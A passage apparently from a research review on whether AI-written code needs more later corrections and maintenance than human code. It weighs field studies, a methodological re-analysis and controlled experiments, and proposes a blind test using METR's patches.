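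Studies of real projects are harder to interpret. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked code in 182 projects after it was merged. AI-written code was later changed about as often as human code, but it was corrected 46% more often. A correction usually means there was a bug, so this is better evidence that reviewers miss errors than that badly written code is harder to maintain. The maintenance burden was also about 6% higher for every ten-point increase in the share of changes that a project merged without review. This may be because review prevents some of the burden, or because careful projects review more.

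In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show how much such results depend on method. They applied the designs of five earlier studies, including Xia and Miller's, to their own data, and a single change in measurement altered all five results. Whether AI-written code seemed to need more corrections depended on how they sorted later changes into corrections and other work. Language models agreed with human labels much better than simple keyword rules did.

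The controlled experiments give the better evidence that two working pieces of code can differ in how much work they cause later, and that this difference is a matter of fact. But neither experiment used patches that maintainers had reviewed, so they don't show that the code maintainers object to is the code that causes more work. METR's patches would allow a direct test. Developers could make the same later change to patches that the maintainers accepted and to working patches that they refused for code quality, without knowing which were which. If the refused patches took no longer to change, many of those refusals would have been about taste.

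The result might also depend on who makes the change. Claude used some extra tokens on messy code but solved just as many tasks, while a volunteer with little free time might give up. METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift as AI agents write and review more of the code. If agents also do most of the maintenance, a patch that people find hard to read could become a good one.
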